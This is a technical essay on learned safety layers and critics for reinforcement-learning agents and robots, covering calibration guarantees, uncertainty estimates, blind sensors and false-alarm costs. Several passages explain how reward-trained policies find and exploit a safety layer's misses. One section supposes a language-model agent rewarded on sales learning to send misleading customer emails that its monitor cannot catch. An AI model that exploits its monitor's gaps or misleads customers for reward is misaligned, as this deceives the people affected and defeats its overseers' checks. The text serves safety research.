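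Confirming a low miss rate takes many examples. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* uses a method that sets the layer's threshold from recorded unsafe actions. To guarantee a miss rate of at most δ, the method needs at least 1/δ − 1 recorded unsafe actions, which is 999 for a rate of 0.1% and about 100,000 for a rate of one in 100,000. But the guarantee covers only a single decision, so the chance of failure still grows with every unsafe action the agent proposes.

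Some proofs show a low failure probability over a whole run, but they assume that most of these errors don't occur. SQRL's guarantee depends on four assumptions, which Srinivasan and colleagues say they make for their analysis "but *not* in our experiments". The proof requires a perfect critic. It also requires that an action's chance of leading directly to a given failure state be either zero or above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.05, a bridge that collapses once in a hundred crossings violates the second requirement. The theorem by Oh and colleagues requires a perfect safety layer, which a learned one can only approximate.

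### How task policies find the gaps

Training a policy on reward can make a safety layer miss unsafe actions much more often than a test on random actions would suggest. Suppose an environment has 100 unsafe shortcuts, each of which saves time and only occasionally ends in failure, and the layer has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each one. If a policy proposes shortcuts at random, the layer accepts 1% of them on average. But a policy that learns from reward tries many shortcuts and repeats the ones that work. There is a 63% chance that the layer accepts at least one of the 100, and once the policy settles on that shortcut, the layer misses every unsafe action the policy proposes.

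The closest measurements come from critics that learn alongside the task policy. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested soft actor-critic with an adaptive penalty on cost. The critic severely underestimated the policy's cost, and the policy often exceeded its cost limit. A policy trained to reduce cost will favour actions whose cost the critic underestimates, and the training rule then spreads these underestimates to other states and actions. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li and Kooij, 2026) also attributes violations by such methods partly to biased cost estimates and partly to exploration that ignores cost.

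Overestimating cost does less damage than underestimating it. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) observes that a policy tends to avoid actions with high cost estimates, which limits how far an overestimate spreads. To counter underestimation, its method uses a memory of past experience to add extra cost in regions where costs have been high.

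These results don't show how often a policy would exploit a frozen, separately trained layer. The problem could be worse there because a frozen critic, unlike one that keeps learning, can't correct an underestimate after the agent experiences the consequences.

The usual defence is to train several critics and judge each action by a pessimistic combination of their scores:

mean score + k × standard deviation.

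If three critics score an action at 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, the mean is 0.08, which is below a threshold of 0.1. With k = 1, adding one standard deviation raises the score to 0.11, so the layer rejects the action. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), which uses this rule to learn from fixed datasets, explains why cost estimates need more protection than reward estimates. Errors in estimated reward do no harm as long as the actions stay in the right order. But cost must be compared with a fixed limit, so an underestimate can make an unsafe policy look acceptable even if the order is right. Guarding against underestimates this way leaves fewer policies to choose from.

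Training can leave a safety layer least reliable on the actions for which it is most needed. Nakamura points out that a critic trained on the fallback policy's own behaviour learns mostly from cautious actions. If the fallback never grasps a bag, for example, the critic gets almost no data about dragging the bag along a table, which is the kind of action a task policy will propose.

### Confidence in unfamiliar states

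A network can be wrong about situations missing from its training data without being uncertain about them. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give an example in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. They trained a world model on images of a simulated car, but the data never showed the car entering one of two forbidden regions. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the imagined car jumped to a safe place on the other side of the image. A safety layer that relied on this prediction would have approved the action.

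Their method, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state, each as a bell-shaped distribution. It then measures their disagreement as

u = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions.

Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. If all the networks make the same vague prediction, perhaps because the outcome is truly random, the two terms are equal and u is zero. If two networks make equally spread predictions that don't overlap, u is log 2, or about 0.69. So u measures uncertainty from a lack of data.

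UNISafe treats a transition as a failure if u is above a limit ε. In place of the classifier's score ℓ(z), the safety margin becomes

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive scaling factor. The algorithm solves the same reachability equation as before with this new margin, so the layer learns to avoid states from which the agent can't help entering unfamiliar territory.

In one test, the car had to stay out of a region that none of the 1,000 training runs entered. The layer correctly classified 93% of the safe states and 95% of the unsafe ones. In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, starting from 1,000 random positions.

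| Layer | Success | Failure | Neither | How often the layer intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent-space layer without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Conservative value estimates without uncertainty (COMBO) | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with the variance of the networks' predictions instead of u | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

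UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the ordinary latent-space layer, but it still failed in one run in five and intervened about five times as often. The version that used variance had slightly fewer failures but left the task unfinished in 28% of runs because it also reacted to ordinary randomness.

Disagreement between networks is only an indirect sign of error, because networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated car that enters a slippery region and moves 1.5 times as fast as it did in training. UNISafe's networks agreed with each other both inside and outside the region, and the car crashed. Another layer, ACoFi, adjusts its threshold when the critic's estimates are inconsistent from one step to the next. It also failed, because the critic had learned from the same faulty world model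 and its estimates were wrong but consistent.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the robot observes one step later. Let ẑ be the predicted latent state and q a radius based on recent prediction errors. Their layer judges an action by

the lowest V(z) among all z within distance q of ẑ.

When predictions are accurate, q is small and the layer behaves almost normally. Prediction errors grew in the slippery region, so the layer accounted for worse outcomes and steered away in time.

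Researchers tested safety layers on a real robot arm by replaying recorded movements that had originally failed to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the images reached the layer ten steps late, or about two thirds of a second, the best competing method corrected only half as many throws as the researchers' own. In a simulated task of placing a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures when the researchers disturbed the world model's predictions, but it often stalled because it classified so many states as unfamiliar.

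A layer that learns from prediction errors can respond only after an error occurs. For the heavily loaded car on the track, the first surprising observation comes at cell 9, when it is too late to stop. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety.

### What calibration guarantees

All these layers need a threshold, and many researchers now choose it with conformal prediction, as AnySafe does. The guarantee of conformal prediction requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the old and new cases would not change their joint probability. A new case is then equally likely to take any place when the cases are ranked by score.

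The guarantee depends on which cases the designer collected. Unfamiliar transitions are by definition missing from the data, so Seo and colleagues calibrated UNISafe on familiar ones. Their guarantee therefore limits false alarms, meaning that in most new runs from the same distribution, the layer will label only a small share of the transitions unfamiliar. It doesn't limit how many unfamiliar transitions the layer misses, or ensure that predictions about familiar ones are correct. The threshold still matters a great deal. In the car test, raising it by 0.3 above the calibrated value increased the share of unsafe states that the layer classified as safe from 5% to 57%.

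Guaranteeing a limit on how often a safety layer misses unsafe actions requires recorded examples of them. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* collected these in a simulated maze, where a ball had to avoid the walls and a block visible only through the camera. An action was unsafe if the ball hit something during the action or while braking afterwards. The paper took one unsafe action from each of 598 episodes, ranked them by the layer's danger score, and set the threshold at the 11th lowest score. A new unsafe action should then fall below the threshold, and so be missed, with a probability of at most 11/599, or 1.8%. In tests, layers built in three ways missed about 2% of unsafe actions, which is consistent with the bound.

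A miss rate averaged over all unsafe actions can hide a serious weakness. One safety layer missed 1.8% of all unsafe actions but 15.3% of those that were unsafe only because of the block. The overall rate was low because most of the danger came from the walls.

The guarantee also depends on how actions are chosen. The 598 examples came from random actions, whereas a planner chooses actions that lead towards a goal. If the planner learns which unsafe actions pass the safety layer, its proposals will have lower scores than the random ones, and the ranking based on the random actions will no longer apply. The paper leaves extending the guarantee to a planner's actions to future work.

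The layer itself also changes the data. Cao and Bansal note that its recovery actions may take the robot into situations absent from the calibration runs. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested a calibrated layer by stopping each run at the first override. This is a fair test of the first decision but gives no evidence about what happens after the layer intervenes.

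Recalibrating during use removes part of the problem. Cao and Bansal use adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts a running error level α_t after every step:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the latest prediction error was larger than the radius and 0 otherwise, α is the share of errors outside the radius that the designer will accept, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. A lower α_t gives a larger radius at the next step. With the paper's values of α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, one error outside the radius lowers α_t by 0.04, and four errors inside it raise α_t by a total of 0.04. The share of errors outside the radius therefore settles near 20%, no matter how the data change.

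The full method also caps the radius, and the cap requires exchangeable calibration runs. With the settings for the simulated arm, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability that the error exceeds the radius in at most 47% of the steps in a 100-step run. This loose limit applies to prediction errors, not failures, and the steps that exceed the radius could occur at the most dangerous moments. The robot experiments are much better evidence for this method than the theorem is.

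### Hazards the layer cannot see

More training data will not help a safety layer if its inputs contain no information about the danger. Kim and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. The arm lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials when its safety layer used both a colour and an infrared camera. With only the colour camera, it failed in 85% of trials.

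Colour images gave much less information about safety than infrared images, but a simple accuracy test would have made the colour camera look adequate. A classifier judged 87% of cases correctly from colour images and 97% from infrared. Because accuracy is misleading when unsafe cases are rare, Kim and colleagues also estimated mutual information, the amount by which an image reduces uncertainty about the safety label. Colour images removed 22% of this uncertainty and infrared images removed 80%.

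In the second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera can detect a spill but can't show beforehand whether the bottle is full. In more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model had predicted a spill probability below 20%. A model that also had a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

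Calibration made the camera-only layer safer but much less useful. Kim and colleagues chose thresholds that should let through about 12% of spills, then ran each layer 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one.

| Sensors | Threshold on the predicted spill probability | Pours allowed, full bottle | Pours allowed, empty bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.02 | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 0.24 | 14% | 60% |

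The camera-only layer couldn't distinguish full bottles from empty ones, so when it blocked 86% of the dangerous pours, it also blocked a similar share of the harmless ones. Calibration can set the miss rate, but it can't provide the missing information about whether a bottle is full.

A safety layer can fail because its encoder discards a hazard that the camera shows. In the maze, the block was visible in every image, but the world model had learned to predict the ball's movement and kept almost no information about the block. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. A layer that used the world model's features made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. Adding safety labels to the world model's training raised the share of pairs judged correctly to only 10%. A separate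 encoder trained on the labels alone raised it to 86%.

The same experiment shows how to measure this weakness before building a layer. The method groups cases with similar features and actions, then calculates the overlap, which is the share of safe actions whose group also contains an unsafe one. If a group has 90 safe actions and one unsafe action, a layer that makes one decision per group has to refuse all 91 to avoid a miss. The overlap was 96–97% for the world model's features and 44–46% for the separate encoder's. Real layers can make finer distinctions, so these are not their false-alarm rates, but the features with less overlap did produce fewer false alarms. At the same miss rate of about 2%, the layer using the world model's features refused 30% of safe actions, and the layer using the separate encoder's refused 16%.

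Better sensors are the most direct solution, though the robot may not need them after training. Kim and colleagues trained a world model to predict infrared images from colour images. Using only a colour camera, the resulting safety layer lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but not how hot the wax was, because the colour images contained little information about temperature. It therefore intervened earlier than necessary and at more variable temperatures.

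### When the fallback policy is no better

The colour-camera layer failed with the wax partly because its fallback policy chose the wrong action. On average the layer intervened while the wax was still well below the limit, but the fallback policy then left the pan on the hotplate in 85% of trials. The world model had not learned what lifting the pan would do, so the fallback policy had no basis for choosing to lift it. Kim and colleagues write that a layer may learn that it should intervene without learning how.

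Like a task policy, a learned fallback policy can exploit the critic's errors. It selects the action with the best predicted safety, which may be an unfamiliar action whose value the critic badly overestimates. In the block-pulling test, the latent-space layer without an uncertainty estimate sometimes proposed such actions. The COMBO version intervened 55% of the time, but the failure rate was the same as with no layer, so frequent intervention is not evidence that a layer provides protection.

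Simple fallbacks are easier to check. In the maze, the fallback was to brake, and in 2,500 simulated runs the ball always came to rest and hit nothing afterwards. If braking works from one state, it also works from the next state along the same braking path, so a layer that starts early enough can keep braking safely. This argument applies only to systems that are safe at rest, which excludes an aircraft in flight or a robot balancing on one leg.

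Sometimes no action is safe, for example after a hard push. A rule that moves the proposal to the nearest safe action is then undefined, because there is no such action. The correction network in FAITH, by Zhang and colleagues, favours the action with the least predicted harm in such cases. If it finds the best solution, the predicted harm of its action exceeds the lowest possible value by at most

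(largest distance between two actions)² / λ,

where λ is the weight on safety in the network's training. For a single control that ranges from −1 to 1, this is 4/λ, so λ = 1,000 brings the action within 0.004 of the least predicted harm. The bound applies to predicted harm, however, and a state in which every option is bad is one where the critic may have little data. The better protection is to intervene earlier, at the price of more false alarms.

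### Harms that nobody labelled

A safety layer learns to prevent only the outcomes labelled as failures. For the rice task, Kim and colleagues labelled a run as a failure if more than five grains visibly spilled. A perfect layer trained on those labels would allow a four-grain spill on every run. That threshold is sensible for a laboratory test but might not be in a kitchen where someone has an allergy.

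Even in a simulator, labels can leave out obvious failures. In the maze experiments, all the encoders and classifiers were trained on labels that counted collisions while the ball was braking but not during the action itself. The labels were corrected before the final evaluation, which was possible because a simulator can replay every episode and report each contact.

A safety layer that treats unfamiliar situations as dangerous can catch some failures it has no labels for, but it works less well than one that also learns from labelled failures. Seo and colleagues trained a layer only on successful block-pulling runs, so every failure was unfamiliar to it. With this layer, 28% of tests ended in failure, compared with 41% without a safety layer and 20% with UNISafe, which also learned from labelled failures.

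A learned safety layer is least useful when failure is a matter of judgement. Suppose it checks a language-model agent's emails to customers before they are sent. A program can detect a deleted file or a wrong address, but whether a message is misleading depends on what the customer will believe, and a misleading message may look much like thousands of harmless ones. The detector has seen many similar messages, so an uncertainty estimate will not flag it. No later event marks the conversation as a failure, so a safety critic has no signal to propagate to earlier steps. If misleading messages increase sales and the agent's reward depends on sales, the agent will learn to send more of them.

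People can label such cases, as the overseers did for Saunders and colleagues' Blocker, but they may disagree. If two careful reviewers disagree about one message in twenty, a measured miss rate of 0.1% means little, because it depends on whose labels the test used. Results from robots are also weak evidence for layers that rely on such labels, since a robot's failures are mostly physical events that a sensor or simulator can confirm.

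The best available check for harms the layer doesn't recognise is to review actions it has accepted, since reviewing only its rejections will never reveal them. This review finds rare harms slowly. If one accepted action in 1,000 causes such a harm and people review 1% of accepted actions, they will see the first case after an average of 100,000 accepted actions.

### The cost of false alarms

Every defence described here makes the layer reject more safe actions, and these rejections have drawbacks too. The researchers ran the same planner with each layer in 150 episodes of the maze. The goal was reachable in 109 of them, and the first two columns include only those.

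| Layer | Goals reached | Stopped before the goal | Episodes that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 48% |
| World model's features | 39% | 61% | 4% |
| World model trained with labels | 32% | 68% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 7% |
| Exact position of the block | 74% | 22% | 3% |

The first two layers prevented most collisions, largely by stopping the ball. The separate encoder let the planner reach as many goals as it reached with no safety layer, but allowed a few more collisions. It would rank last of the four layers on collisions alone. These results come from one simulated maze and one world model, so the size of the differences may not carry over to other systems.

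Stopping the agent can be dangerous, as when a car stops on a motorway, though a robot arm that freezes over a table is usually safe. Cao and Bansal are right to treat an unfinished task as less serious than an irreversible failure when leaving it unfinished does no damage. They attribute many of the unfinished runs in their tests to the task policy, which had never learned to resume after an intervention.

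False alarms can also give operators a strong reason to loosen the layer's threshold. Suppose 1% of a competent policy's proposals are unsafe, and the layer catches 98% of these but rejects 16% of safe proposals, as the separate encoder's layer did on random actions. Out of 1,000 proposals, it correctly rejects about 10 and wrongly rejects about 158. An operator who checks the rejections will find that roughly 16 out of every 17 were unnecessary.

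The maze data show what loosening would do for that layer.

| Permitted miss rate | Safe actions refused | Chance of at least one miss in 10 unsafe proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 28% | 2% |
| 1% | 21% | 10% |
| 2% | 16% | 18% |
| 10% | 7% | 65% |
| 20% | 4% | 89% |

The last column assumes that misses are independent and occur at the permitted rate. Raising the permitted miss rate from 2% to 10% removes more than half of the false alarms, which the operator will notice at once. The extra misses may go unnoticed for a long time, because a good task policy rarely proposes anything unsafe. A period without incidents after the change is therefore poor evidence that the new threshold is safe.

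A better detector reduces false alarms without letting more unsafe actions through. At a permitted miss rate of 1%, the layer that used the world model's features refused 40% of safe actions, and the one with the separate encoder refused 21%. At a permitted miss rate of 20%, both refused about 4%. Feature quality therefore matters most at strict settings, and a comparison at a loose setting could miss the difference.
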